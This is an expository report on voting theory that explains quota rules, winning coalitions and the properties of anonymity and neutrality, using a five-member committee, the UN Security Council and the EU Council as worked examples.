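# Quota and Quorum Rules in Collective Decisions: Which Thresholds Are Anonymous, Neutral or Positive

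## Winning coalitions and thresholds

Under a quota rule, a group passes a proposal when the number of supporters reaches a fixed threshold, the quota. A town council adopts its budget when more than half of the councillors vote for it, the US Senate needs three fifths of its members to close a debate, and an American criminal jury must be unanimous to convict. Other rules also depend on who the supporters are. For example, a bill may need a majority in each of two chambers, or the consent of one particular member. Social choice theory, which studies how individual opinions combine into collective ones, describes all these rules by listing the groups of voters who can pass a proposal.

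The choice of threshold affects how hard it is to pass a proposal. It also determines whether the rule favours yes or no and, when a group decides several connected questions, whether its answers are consistent.

### A rule as a list of coalitions

Each of n voters reports yes or no on a single question. The list of their reports is the *profile*. Because there are only two possible reports, a profile amounts to the set of voters who said yes. Any set of voters, including the empty set and the set of all voters, is a *coalition*, so there are 2ⁿ coalitions. A rule must give an answer for every profile, so a list of the coalitions whose support produces a yes describes it completely. Those coalitions are winning, and the others are losing.

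The running example is a committee of five members, A, B, C, D and E, chaired by A. They can form 32 coalitions. Under simple majority, sixteen of these win: the ten with three members, the five with four, and the full committee.

Not every list makes a sensible rule. Suppose the committee passes a proposal whenever an odd number of members support it. This rule also has sixteen winning coalitions. If A, B and C vote yes and D and E vote no, the proposal passes. If D then switches to yes, the proposal has four supporters and fails because of D's support. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring the list to be closed under adding voters, which means that if a coalition wins, so does every larger coalition that contains it. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) puts the condition plainly, saying that adding a voter cannot turn a winning coalition into a losing one. A list that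 meets this condition is a *winning family*.

Whether closure is a real restriction depends on the definition of "winning". If a coalition wins when the question passes with exactly those supporters, closure is an extra condition, and some papers state it separately. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026), for instance, starts with the list of winning coalitions and treats closure as a property that a game may or may not have. If a coalition wins when its support is enough *whatever the others do*, closure holds automatically, since the extra members of a larger coalition are among "the others". Under the odd-number rule, sixteen coalitions win in the first sense but only the full committee wins in the second. The two definitions always agree for a closed list, which is a good reason to work with closed lists.

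With five voters, there are more than four billion possible lists of winning coalitions. Of these, 7,581 are closed under adding voters, and only seven of those are quota rules.

A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. Every winning coalition contains a minimal one, and by closure every coalition that contains a minimal one wins, so the minimal ones determine the whole family. For simple majority among five voters, it is enough to list the ten groups of three.

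### Where the idea comes from

The division into winning and losing coalitions goes back to the chapter on simple games in von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (2007), first published in 1944. Their definition was narrower than the one used here, as Valentiner and Volić note in *The topology of simple games* (2025). Von Neumann and Morgenstern were working with zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so whenever voters split into two sides, exactly one side had to win. Simple majority among five voters fits that definition, but a rule that needs four votes does not, because both sides lose when the vote splits three to two.

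Lloyd Shapley dropped this restriction. In his RAND Corporation memorandum *Simple Games* (1954), he defined simple games as those in which each coalition either wins or is powerless, and tabulated all of them with up to four players. The journal version, *Simple games* (1962), opens with parliamentary bodies, where coalitions are "either all-powerful or ineffectual".

In later work, economists who study voting often call a winning family a *committee*, and *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) uses "committee" and "simple game" as synonyms. The more algebraic papers use the term *order filter* for a winning family.

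Not all of game theory carries over to voting. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, agree that yes-or-no decision rules and simple games have the same structure, but they object to treating a vote as a contest for a prize that the winners divide. Most votes produce a public good or a public bad, which affects the losers too. Felsenthal and Machover also point out that a rule under which two separate groups can both win makes little sense as a bargaining game but can still be a usable decision rule.

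### Quotas and vetoes in a committee of five

A winning family has a *quota* q when the question passes exactly when at least q voters support it. *Simple majority* is the smallest quota above half of the voters, which is n/2 rounded down, plus 1. That makes 3 for five voters and 4 for six, so a tie of three against three fails. A *supermajority* is any quota higher than simple majority, and *unanimity* is the quota n. (In Dietrich and List's *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (2007), the term "special majority" covers only the quotas strictly between simple majority and unanimity.)

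Rulebooks usually state the quota as a fraction, which is equivalent to a number of votes as long as the number of voters is fixed. In small bodies, though, different fractions can give the same rule. With five voters, two thirds is 3.33 and three quarters is 3.75, so either requirement means four votes. "At least three fifths" means three votes, which is the same as simple majority.

*Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) defines a coalition as *blocking* if the voters outside it form a losing coalition, so that the question fails when all its members vote no. Valentiner and Volić also require the blocking coalition itself to be losing. Under their definition, simple majority among five voters has no blocking coalitions, although any three voters can stop a proposal by voting against it. They remark that the blocking coalitions are the winning coalitions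 of the "dual" game, in which a coalition wins when its complement loses in the original game. That is true only under the first, wider definition, which is the better one to use.

With n voters and a quota of q, a coalition blocks when fewer than q voters remain outside it, so it must have at least n − q + 1 members. Raising the quota by one therefore lowers the number needed to block by one. In a committee of five, quotas of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 require 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 members to block, respectively.

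| Rule | Minimal winning coalitions | Winning coalitions, out of 32 | Minimal blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota 0 | the empty coalition | 32 | none |
| Quota 1 | any one member | 31 | all five |
| Quota 3 (simple majority) | any three | 16 | any three |
| Quota 4 (supermajority) | any four | 6 | any two |
| Quota 5 (unanimity) | all five | 1 | any one |
| Majority with chair's veto | A and any two others | 11 | A alone, or any three of the others |
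| Quota 6 | none | 0 | the empty coalition |

Suppose that A, B and C vote for a proposal and D and E vote against it. The proposal passes with a quota of 1 or 3 and fails with a quota of 4 or 5. With a quota of 4, two opponents are enough to block it.

Quota 1 and quota 5 are the same rule with yes and no swapped. Among five voters, a proposal passes under quota 1 unless all five say no, and fails under quota 5 unless all five say yes. Valentiner and Volić illustrate this with the American jury, where one yes is enough if "yes" means innocent and every juror must say yes if it means guilty, provided that every failure to convict counts as an acquittal.

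If the chair, A, has a veto, a proposal needs a simple majority that includes A. The coalition of A, B and C then wins with three members, while B, C, D and E lose with four. No quota on the number of members can produce this pattern, because any four members meet a quota that three members meet. Unequal votes can produce it. If A has three votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs five votes, then A needs two colleagues to pass it, and the other four members together are one vote short.

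Weights cannot express every family of winning coalitions either, so listing the winning coalitions is the more general way to describe a rule. Valentiner and Volić give a case with four voters, where the minimal winning coalitions are voters 1 and 2 together, and voters 3 and 4 together. Suppose some weights and a threshold reproduced this rule. Both pairs reach the threshold, so the four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But voters 1 and 3 together lose, and so do voters 2 and 4, so the same four weights add up to less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. The procedure for amending the Canadian constitution is a real rule that no system of weights can express.

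The two extreme quotas are mistakes as practical rules. With a quota of 0, every proposal passes, even one that all five members oppose. With a quota of 6, no proposal passes, even one that all five support. Both still count as winning families because they are closed under adding voters. They are the only winning families in which the empty coalition wins or the full committee loses, because if the empty coalition wins, closure makes every coalition win, and if the full committee loses, every coalition loses.

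Definitions differ on whether a quota can be 0 or n + 1. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) restricts quotas to between 1 and n. Dietrich and List use the same range in their main definition, but mention in a footnote that their characterization of quota rules still holds with 0 and n + 1 included if one drops the requirement that every proposition be sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. The difference matters because a theorem about "all quota rules" can be true with one range and false with the other. A *positive quota* is a quota of at least 1.

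### Two meanings of "quorum"

In the mathematical literature, a *quorum system* is a winning family in which any two winning coalitions share at least one voter. Savaglio and Vannucci (2022) use the term this way in *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation*, and also call such a family "transversal". Simple majority in the committee of five is an example, because two groups of three with no member in common would require six people. Quota 1 is not, because A and B can each win alone.

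In parliamentary language, a quorum is a minimum attendance or participation. To keep this sense separate, this report uses *turnout quorum* for a minimum number of votes, or of yes votes, that a result needs to count. Suppose the committee decides by a majority of those voting, provided that at least four members vote. If A, B and C vote yes and the others stay at home, the vote does not count. If D also votes, and votes no, the vote counts and the proposal passes by three to one.

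The supporters were the same three people both times, so no list of winning coalitions can represent this rule. Such a list assumes that everyone who does not vote yes votes no. Felsenthal and Machover raise this objection to a standard textbook example, the United Nations Security Council. Valentiner and Volić, like many others, cite its five permanent members as voters with a veto, which is correct for no votes. But a permanent member's abstention has a different effect from either a yes or a no, so a model with only two possible reports cannot represent it.

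### Several questions at once

When a group decides several questions, a rule can assign each question its own family of winning coalitions. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied such rules for voters choosing a subset of a set of objects, as when a club decides which applicants to admit. The group chooses an object if the voters who support it form one of that object's winning coalitions.

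If each of these families has a quota, the rule reduces to a list of numbers, one per question, which Dietrich and List call a *family of thresholds*. This is different from a winning family, which is a collection of coalitions for a single question. Suppose the committee of five needs one vote to put an item on its agenda, three to approve spending and four to change its statutes. Its family of thresholds is (1, 3, 4). If A, B and C vote yes on all three matters and D and E vote no, the item goes on the agenda and the spending is approved, but the statutes stay as they are.

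Dietrich and List treat a proposition and its negation as separate items, each with its own threshold. If the thresholds for "the statutes should change" and "the statutes should not change" are both 4, a five-member committee split three to two accepts neither. Under a single family of winning coalitions, by contrast, a proposal that does not pass is rejected.

### The properties at issue

Several properties require equal treatment of voters, answers or questions. *Anonymity* means that the result does not change when voters swap their reports. *Yes-no neutrality* means that reversing every voter's answer reverses the result. *Neutrality between questions* means that every question has the same winning family, and *weak neutrality* requires this only where two questions can be answered yes together.

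Other conditions concern how support affects the result. *Monotonicity* means that more support for a result never overturns it. For a single yes-or-no question, this means that a winning coalition still wins when voters join it. A positive quota ensures that nothing passes without any support. *Positive responsiveness* means that if one voter moves towards an option in a tie, that option wins.

The remaining properties concern what voters want as well as what they report. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting. It is *efficient* if there is never another possible outcome that every voter prefers. When the group has to rank several options, *weak Pareto* requires it to prefer x to y whenever every voter strictly does, and *basic Pareto* requires it to find x at least as good as y whenever every voter does.

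## Anonymity: when only the number of supporters counts

If A votes yes and D votes no in the committee of five, an anonymous rule gives the same result when they swap ballots, however B, C and E voted. Any rule based on a single count of secret ballots is anonymous, because the tellers cannot see who cast which ballot.

### Why an anonymous rule has a quota

Every quota rule is anonymous, since swapping voters doesn't change the number of supporters. Conversely, every anonymous winning family has a quota, which takes three steps to prove.

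1. *Coalitions of the same size win or lose together.* Compare {A, B, C} with {B, D, E}. B belongs to both. The remaining members pair off, A with D and C with E, because the two coalitions are equally large. Start from the profile in which exactly A, B and C say yes, and let each pair swap reports. Now exactly B, D and E say yes, and by anonymity the result is the same. This pairing works for any two coalitions of equal size.
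2. *If one size wins, every larger size wins.* Suppose the coalitions of three win. Add a voter to one of them and, by closure, the new coalition of four wins. By step 1, so does every other coalition of four.
3. *The smallest winning size is the quota.* Call it q. Every coalition with at least q members wins and no smaller one does. If no coalition wins at all, q is n + 1.

The proof needs closure, because without it a rule can be anonymous and still have no quota. The odd-number rule from the previous section is an example, since it depends only on how many members say yes. For five voters, an anonymous list can include or leave out each of the six coalition sizes from zero to five, which makes 64 lists. Only seven of these are closed, and they are the quota rules.

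*A note on simple games with two equivalence classes of players* (2021) contains the same result for games in which all players are equivalent. Its count is n rather than the n + 2 derived above, because its definition excludes the quotas 0 and n + 1.

When a group decides several questions, each using only the reports on that question, the proof applies to each question separately, so the quotas can differ. The committee's rule, with thresholds of 1, 3 and 4 for its agenda, spending and statutes, is therefore anonymous. Savaglio and Vannucci describe such rules as "clearly anonymous, but not necessarily neutral". A theorem in *Liquid Democracy* (2016), a study of vote delegation, likewise requires a uniform quota only if the rule is also neutral between questions.

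Real bodies use different quotas for different decisions. The Council of the European Union, where the governments of the 27 member states vote on EU law, needs 14 votes to adopt its own rules of procedure but unanimity to admit a new member state, according to its *Voting system*.

### Rules that fail the test

Suppose the committee's statutes name A, B and C, and a proposal passes only if all three agree, so D and E never affect the result. Although three is also a simple majority of five, the outcome depends on who votes yes, not just on how many do. A, B and C can pass a proposal alone, while A, B, D and E together cannot. If A, B and C vote yes and D votes no, the proposal passes, but it fails if C and D swap votes.

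The UN Security Council's voting rule is not anonymous on non-procedural matters, because five members have a veto. According to the United Nations' *Voting system*, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and a no from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States defeats it. Suppose the five permanent members and four elected members vote yes, and the other six vote no, so the resolution passes. If France swaps votes with one of the six, there are still nine supporters, but the resolution fails. When every member votes yes or no, 9,949 of the 32,768 possible coalitions of supporters have at least nine members, but only 848 of those include all five permanent members and can pass a resolution. On procedural matters any nine votes are enough, so the rule is anonymous.

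The Council of the European Union adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so if only three vote against, the proposal passes whatever their population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. When the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72% (20 of 27).

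The rule fails the test because of its population condition. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2024/3231* (Council of the European Union, 2024) gives the 2025 population shares as 18.49% for Germany, 13.23% for Italy and 8.33% for Poland. Suppose these three and Malta vote no. The 23 supporters represent just under 60% of the population, so the proposal fails. If Germany and Luxembourg swap votes, there are still 23 supporters, but they represent about 78% of the population, so the proposal passes.

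### Equal seats without anonymity

In all these examples some voters matter more than others. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Equitable Voting Rules* that anonymity requires more than treating voters equally. In their example, voters 1, 2 and 3 live in one county, 4, 5 and 6 in a second, and 7, 8 and 9 in a third. Each county decides by majority, and the majority of counties decides the result.

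Suppose nine voters are divided in order into three counties of three. Each county votes with its majority, and a proposal passes if at least two counties vote yes. If voters 1 to 5 support a proposal and voters 6 to 9 oppose it, the first two counties vote yes and it passes. If voters 5 and 9 then swap votes, the second county switches to no, the third still votes no, and the proposal fails though it still has five supporters. So the rule is not anonymous. Yet it is hard to name a privileged voter, because voters 1 and 2 are interchangeable within their county, and voters 1 and 4 are interchangeable if the first two counties trade places as a whole.

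Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate moves the first into the second's seat and never changes a result. Anonymity requires that *every* rearrangement leave all results unchanged. Under an equitable rule, a voter who doesn't yet know how people will vote has no reason to prefer one seat to another. Under an anonymous rule, the voter also has no reason to care where anyone else sits.

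Under the county rule, four voters can win if they include two from each of two counties, such as 1, 2, 4 and 5, however the other five vote. Of the 126 possible groups of four, 27 win. When one of these groups wins, the other five voters lose, so 27 of the 126 groups of five lose. If every voter tosses a coin, each has a one in four chance of deciding the result, because the other two voters in the county must split, and so must the other two counties. This chance is the same for every voter, but slightly lower than under simple majority, where it is about 27%.

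Equitable rules can settle an even split without favouring yes or no, which anonymous rules cannot do. With six voters, an anonymous rule must treat all twenty groups of three alike, so when three face three, either both sides count as winning or neither does. Suppose instead that five voters sit at a round table and the sixth sits in the middle. Any four voters win, and so do two neighbours at the table together with either the voter in the middle or the voter sitting opposite them. This gives ten winning groups of three, one from each opposing pair, and each voter belongs to five of them. *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (2026) gives this rule in algebraic form and proves that all six seats are interchangeable, including the one in the middle.

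Four voters cannot do this, because the three winning pairs have six places between them, and six places cannot be divided equally among four voters. The general question of which even numbers of voters allow it is still open and goes back to the mathematician John Isbell in 1960.

Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, require only that voters have equal influence, and they completely solve this weaker version of the problem. One of their two measures of influence is the Shapley–Shubik index, a voter's chance of turning a losing coalition into a winning one when the voters join in random order. Rules that never tie, treat the two sides alike and equalise this index exist for every number of voters except the powers of two from 2 upwards. Equal influence does not guarantee interchangeable seats. They construct a rule for nine voters in which everyone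 has the same influence, but no rearrangement can put voter 1 in voter 2's seat without changing some result.

### How few voters can win

If four of nine voters can win, how small can a winning coalition be under an equitable rule? In this literature, a coalition wins only if it can force either answer, yes or no, whatever the others do.

Grouping counties into regions quickly reduces the number of supporters needed to win. If 27 voters are divided into three regions, each with three counties of three voters, eight supporters can be enough, with two in each of two counties in each of two regions. Bartholdi and colleagues show that, with n voters, no equitable rule built from such layers of majorities can have winning coalitions smaller than about n to the power 0.63.

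Another of their rules does better in large groups. A square number of voters are arranged in a grid, so each sits on one row committee and one column committee. If some row and some column are both unanimous for the same answer, that answer wins. Otherwise the majority decides. Opposite answers can't both qualify, because every row crosses every column and the voter at the crossing has only one vote.

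| Voters | Simple majority | Nested groups of three | Row and column | Lower limit, √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 81 | 41 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 6,561 | 3,281 | 256 | 161 | 81 |

When the number of voters n is not a perfect square, Bartholdi and colleagues seat the voters in a circle. The option with the longest unbroken run of neighbouring supporters wins, and majority rule decides if the longest runs tie. A coalition can win with about √n neighbours in a row, plus members spaced about √n apart around the rest of the circle to stop opponents from forming a longer run. This takes 2√n − 1 members, with √n rounded up.

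The definition needs a small correction. It uses majority rule whenever two runs tie for longest, even if both are runs of no votes. If a voter inside one of those runs switches to yes, the other can become the only longest run, and a proposal that was passing then fails because it gained a supporter. Comparing the longest run of yes votes with the longest run of no votes avoids this and keeps the bound.

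No equitable rule for n voters can have a winning coalition smaller than √n. For example, suppose 100 voters sit in a circle, a rule's results never change when the circle rotates, and nine of the voters form a winning coalition. Rotating that coalition by k places must give another winning coalition. The two overlap only if two members of the original sit k places apart or k is zero. Nine members form 81 ordered pairs, counting each member paired with itself, so at most 81 of the 100 rotations produce an overlap. Some other rotation therefore gives a winning coalition that shares no members with the first. If one coalition voted yes and the other no, both would have to win, which is impossible.

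The general proof replaces rotations with the full set of rearrangements of voters that never change a result. In an equitable rule with n voters, exactly one in n of these rearrangements moves a given voter to a given seat. A winning coalition of s members has s² pairings of a member with a member's seat, so at most s²/n of the rearrangements move some member to a member's seat. Every rearrangement must do this, so s² is at least n.

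The limit holds only if a coalition must be able to force either answer. A quota of 1 is anonymous, and it lets a single voter pass a proposal but not defeat one.

Bartholdi and colleagues point out that √n is nearly 12,000 people in an electorate of 140 million, and that blocs of about this size are powerful under simple majority too. If everyone else tossed a coin, a bloc of √n voters would get its way about 84% of the time. But real voters do not vote at random, and a bloc of 12,000 could not overturn a lead of a million votes. Under the longest-run rule, however, a well-placed coalition of about 24,000 would beat everyone else combined. A rule can therefore treat all seats equally and still be one that few people would accept as democratic.

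This freedom largely disappears if the rule must also treat groups of voters alike. The county rule doesn't, because voters 1 and 2 share a county and voters 1 and 4 do not. If all ordered pairs of voters must be interchangeable, then for almost every size of electorate simple majority is the only rule that is yes-no neutral and positively responsive. One exception is a seven-voter rule under which three voters can win. If all ordered groups of six must be interchangeable, there are no exceptions. May's theorem, the classic argument for simple majority, therefore assumes full anonymity where a much weaker condition would be enough.

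### Asking the voters in order

Equitable rules give up anonymity but still treat all seats alike. In *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024) let the seats differ too. They argue that few real political systems decide by the number of supporters alone, and that seniority or expertise can justify giving some voters more influence.

A sequential unanimity rule works through a fixed list of groups. If the first group is unanimous, its choice wins. If not, the rule moves to the second group, and so on. The last group contains only one voter, who belongs to no other group, so the rule always reaches a decision.

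In their example, a hiring panel of seven professors is choosing between Ann and Bob. Professors 1 and 2 are full professors with weight 4 each, 3 and 4 are associates with weight 2 each, and 5, 6 and 7 are assistants with weight 1 each. A candidate needs at least 8 of the total weight of 15. There are fifteen minimal winning coalitions, but the panel doesn't have to search through them. It asks 1 and 2 first. If they disagree, it asks 3 and 4, then 5 and 6 if those two also disagree, and finally 7 if there is still a tie. If all seven professors chose by tossing coins, the panel would consult between three and four of them on average. Professor 7 would have a one in eight chance of deciding the result, the same as 5 or 6, despite looking like a tie-breaker with special power. The chance would be one in four for an associate and one in two for a full professor.

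These rules are neutral between the two candidates and strategy-proof. If Bob is winning and a professor prefers Ann, the professor's only possible misreport is to name Bob, which can make an earlier group unanimous for Bob but never for Ann. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou also prove, conversely, that when every voter strictly prefers one of two candidates, each neutral and strategy-proof rule is equivalent to some sequential unanimity rule.

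By the converse, the family includes simple majority for any odd number of voters. With three voters, for instance, it is enough to ask voters 1 and 2 and let voter 3 decide if they disagree. The result always matches the majority, so the rule is anonymous even though voter 3 seems to have a different role. Supermajorities are also anonymous, but they fall outside the family because they favour one answer over the other.

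### Federal and weighted bodies

When the members of a body are states, arguments about anonymity are often about who the voters are. A quota on the number of states is anonymous among states but ignores their populations. By the 2025 figures, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have 66% of the EU's population. If the Council used a quota of 22 states, more than 80% of its members, the other 22 could still pass a law over the objections of five governments that represent two thirds of the people.

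The geneticist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that weights proportional to population give large countries too much power. Suppose citizens vote independently, as if tossing coins, and each country's delegate follows the national majority. A citizen's chance of deciding the national vote is then inversely proportional to the square root of the population. In a country four times as large, the chance is half as great, so the delegate needs twice the power to make up for it. Penrose therefore proposed weights proportional to the square root of population. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because if opinion across a country swings together, the chance of a near-tie falls faster as population grows, and weights closer to proportional are fair.

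Grouping voters also makes the result depend on who lives where. The county rule is equitable only because its counties are equally large. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of 1,000 voters in three counties, two of which have one resident each. Those two residents can outvote the other 998. Even with equal counties, four supporters among nine voters win if two live in each of two counties, but lose if three of them share a county. Whoever draws the boundaries can exploit this. Bartholdi and colleagues treat vulnerability to manipulation as separate from equity, which is fair as a definition. In practice, though, this vulnerability is a strong argument for anonymity, since boundaries cannot affect a single count of all the votes.

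Unequal weights also need updating. The Council revises its population figures every January, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) did for 2026, so a coalition can stop winning even if the thresholds stay the same. By contrast, the UN Charter gives five countries a veto because of their key roles in founding the organisation and the part they were expected to play in keeping the peace, but the list of permanent members does not adjust when the balance of power shifts.

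The EU's double majority is a compromise between equal states and equal citizens, and it makes passing laws much harder than requiring 15 states alone would. If each state were equally likely to vote yes or no, a proposal would have the support of at least 15 states 35% of the time but would pass only 13.2% of the time. Petróczy and Csató (2026) found in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* that other thresholds for states and population could raise the 13.2% to 20.8% without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by 3.5% or more.

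## Neutrality: between yes and no, between questions, between options

An anonymous rule treats all voters alike, and a neutral rule treats alike the things they vote on. Those things can be the answers yes and no, the questions before the group, or the options it chooses among. Social choice theorists call all three requirements neutrality, but a rule can meet one and fail another. For instance, if a committee of five requires four yes votes to pass any proposal, its rule is neutral between questions but not between yes and no.

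### Between yes and no

A rule is yes-no neutral if reversing every voter's answer reverses the result. Suppose the committee has a quota of 4, and A, B and C vote yes while D and E vote no. The proposal gets three yes votes and fails. If all five members reverse their answers, it gets two yes votes and fails again, so the rule is not yes-no neutral. With a quota of 3, the proposal passes on the original votes and fails on the reversed ones.

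If every voter reverses their answer, the new supporters are the voters who were outside the original coalition of supporters. A winning family is therefore yes-no neutral if a coalition wins exactly when the voters outside it lose. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou call such families strong simple games. Of the 7,581 winning families for five voters, 81 meet this condition, and only one of these has a quota.

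That quota has to be (n + 1)/2, as two comparisons show:

1. A coalition of exactly q voters wins, so the n − q voters outside it must lose. That means n − q is less than q, so 2q is at least n + 1.
2. A coalition of q − 1 voters loses, so the n − q + 1 voters outside it must win. That means n − q + 1 is at least q, so 2q is at most n + 1.

Together these give q = (n + 1)/2, which is a whole number only if n is odd. Since every anonymous winning family has a quota, simple majority among an odd number of voters is the only winning family that is both anonymous and yes-no neutral. May's theorem reaches a similar conclusion for rules that allow ties. Supermajority quotas favour no, while quotas below a simple majority favour yes.

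### Three ways to handle a tie

Suppose a sixth member, F, joins the committee, and the vote splits three to three. Neither side has enough votes under a quota of 4, but both do under a quota of 3. The committee can give someone a casting vote, set a default answer or allow ties, and each option violates a different property.

A rule with a casting vote is yes-no neutral but not anonymous. If the chair of a six-member committee, A, votes and also breaks ties, A in effect has two votes out of seven. If every member tosses a coin, A has a 62.5% chance of deciding the result, and each of the others has a 25% chance. Dhar and colleagues calculate that in a committee of four the chances are 75% and 25%. With two voters, the casting vote makes its holder a dictator, and no other yes-no neutral winning family exists. If the proposal passes when voter 1 says yes and voter 2 says no, then by closure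 it also passes when both say yes, and by neutrality it fails whenever voter 1 says no. Dhar and colleagues prove that for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8, there is a yes-no neutral rule that never ties and gives all voters the same chance of deciding a coin-toss vote.

A casting vote creates less inequality among voters if its holder has no other vote. The US Vice President presides over the Senate and votes only to break ties. When all 100 senators vote, this is the same rule as simple majority among 101 people, because a 101st vote could only matter if the other 100 were evenly split. The Vice President then has exactly as much power as a senator. If one senator is absent, the other 99 cannot tie, so the Vice President cannot vote.

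A rule with a default answer keeps anonymity but gives up yes-no neutrality. Simple majority among six voters is such a rule, because a proposal fails on a 3–3 tie. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, list the US Senate, the Australian House of Representatives and the Japanese Diet as using casting votes, and the Australian Senate, the British House of Commons and New Zealand's parliament as keeping the status quo. The Commons is a mixture, since its Speaker has a casting vote but by convention uses it to allow further debate or to leave the law as it is.

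Allowing ties keeps both kinds of equal treatment, but the group may not reach a decision. Tossing a coin produces a decision and favours neither side, but the votes alone no longer determine the result. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version of this for elections, sports leagues and chess tournaments. If two contenders are tied and some relabelling swaps them without changing the data, a rule that treats contenders alike cannot rank one above the other. Breaking such a tie requires something from outside the data, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order.

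This matters less in larger groups. If everyone votes by coin toss, six voters tie 31% of the time, a hundred voters 8% and a million voters less than 0.1%.

### Between questions

A rule is neutral between questions if every question has the same winning family. For a quota rule, this means every question has the same quota. The committee's rule is not neutral between questions, because its threshold is 1 for the agenda, 3 for spending and 4 for statutes. It would be neutral with a quota of 4 for all three.

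Neutrality between questions and yes-no neutrality do not imply each other. A quota of 4 on every question is neutral between questions but not between yes and no. If a simple majority sets the agenda and A alone decides on spending, the rule is yes-no neutral on each question but not neutral between them, because the two questions have different winning families. An anonymous rule that is yes-no neutral on every question is also neutral between questions, because only one quota is yes-no neutral.

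The wording of a question can also affect the outcome. If a proposal needs q of n votes, n − q + 1 voters can block it, so the opposite proposal has a quota of n − q + 1. The two quotas are equal only when q is (n + 1)/2. A body that uses the same supermajority quota for every proposal therefore has to decide which wording counts as the proposal. "Shall the treaty be renewed?" and "Shall the treaty lapse?" present the same choice, but a quota of four votes favors keeping the treaty under the second wording and ending it under the first.

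### Weak neutrality

Savaglio and Vannucci define a weaker requirement for cases where some answers exclude others. A rule is *weakly neutral* if any two questions that can both be answered yes at once have the same winning family.

Suppose the five-member committee votes on whether to appoint Ann and whether to appoint Bob. If there are two vacancies, it can appoint both, so weak neutrality requires the same quota for each. If there is only one vacancy, it can appoint at most one of them, and weak neutrality allows a quota of 3 for Ann and 4 for Bob, perhaps because Bob is related to a member. They cannot both be appointed, because that would take seven votes and each member supports at most one candidate. Neutrality between questions would require equal quotas in both cases. The single-vacancy example is unusually permissive. When a group ranks several options, a chain of compatible questions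 can extend the equal-quota requirement to questions that are not compatible with each other.

Savaglio and Vannucci also define plain "neutrality" as a condition on whole outcomes. If any relabelling of the possible outcomes is applied to everyone's reports, the result must change in the same way. Even simple majority on two separate questions fails this test. Suppose three voters report (yes, yes), (yes, no) and (no, yes). The majority result is (yes, yes). Now exchange the labels of the outcomes (yes, yes) and (yes, no). The reports become (yes, no), (yes, yes) and (no, yes), and the majority result is still (yes, yes), although neutrality requires (yes, no). The exchange does not relabel each question's answers separately, so this failure is no reason to object to majority voting.

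### Between options

When a group chooses between options, neutrality means that if two options are swapped in every voter's report, they are also swapped in the result. Suppose x beats y whenever at least q voters prefer x, and y beats x whenever at least q voters prefer y. This rule is neutral for any supermajority quota, but it often gives no winner. With five voters and a quota of 4, neither option wins if the vote splits three to two, as it does in 20 of the 32 possible profiles. With a quota of 5, there is no winner in 30 of the 32.

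If y is the status quo and stays unless at least four voters prefer x, there is always a result, but the rule is no longer neutral. If three voters prefer x, y stays. If x were the status quo and three voters preferred y, x would stay. The same margin can therefore give opposite results, depending on which option is the status quo.

Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, distinguish symmetrical and asymmetrical versions of a special majority. They argue that the usual complaint about conservative bias applies only to the asymmetrical version, and that the drawback of the symmetrical one is that it often gives no verdict. This is correct about the rules themselves, but a legislature that reaches no verdict usually leaves the law as it is. In practice, then, the symmetrical version has the same effect as the asymmetrical one unless some other procedure settles the matter.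 Goodin and List suggest several, including "judicial extrapolation".

With three or more options, pairwise contests may give no overall winner even at simple majority. Suppose one voter ranks a above b above c, a second ranks b above c above a, and a third ranks c above a above b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. No rule that picks a single winner from these ballots can be both anonymous and neutral. If we replace a with b, b with c and c with a on every ballot, we get the same three ballots, cast by different voters. An anonymous rule must then pick the same winner as before, but a neutral rule must pick the option that replaced that winner.

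### Always electing one winner

The numbers of voters and options determine whether any anonymous and neutral rule can always elect a single winner. The economist Hervé Moulin found two conditions for n voters who each rank m options without ties.

- Such a rule exists if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, where the same divisor may appear several times. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives the condition in this form.
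- If the rule must also be efficient, so that it never elects an option when every voter prefers some other one, it exists if and only if no number from 2 to m divides n. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, write this as gcd(n, m!) = 1.

For two options, both conditions require an odd number of voters, in line with the result for quotas. For more options they come apart.

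| Voters | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | inefficient only | none | inefficient only |
| 3 | efficient | none | inefficient only | inefficient only |
| 4 | none | inefficient only | none | inefficient only |
| 5 | efficient | efficient | efficient | none |
| 6 | none | none | none | none |
| 7 | efficient | efficient | efficient | efficient |

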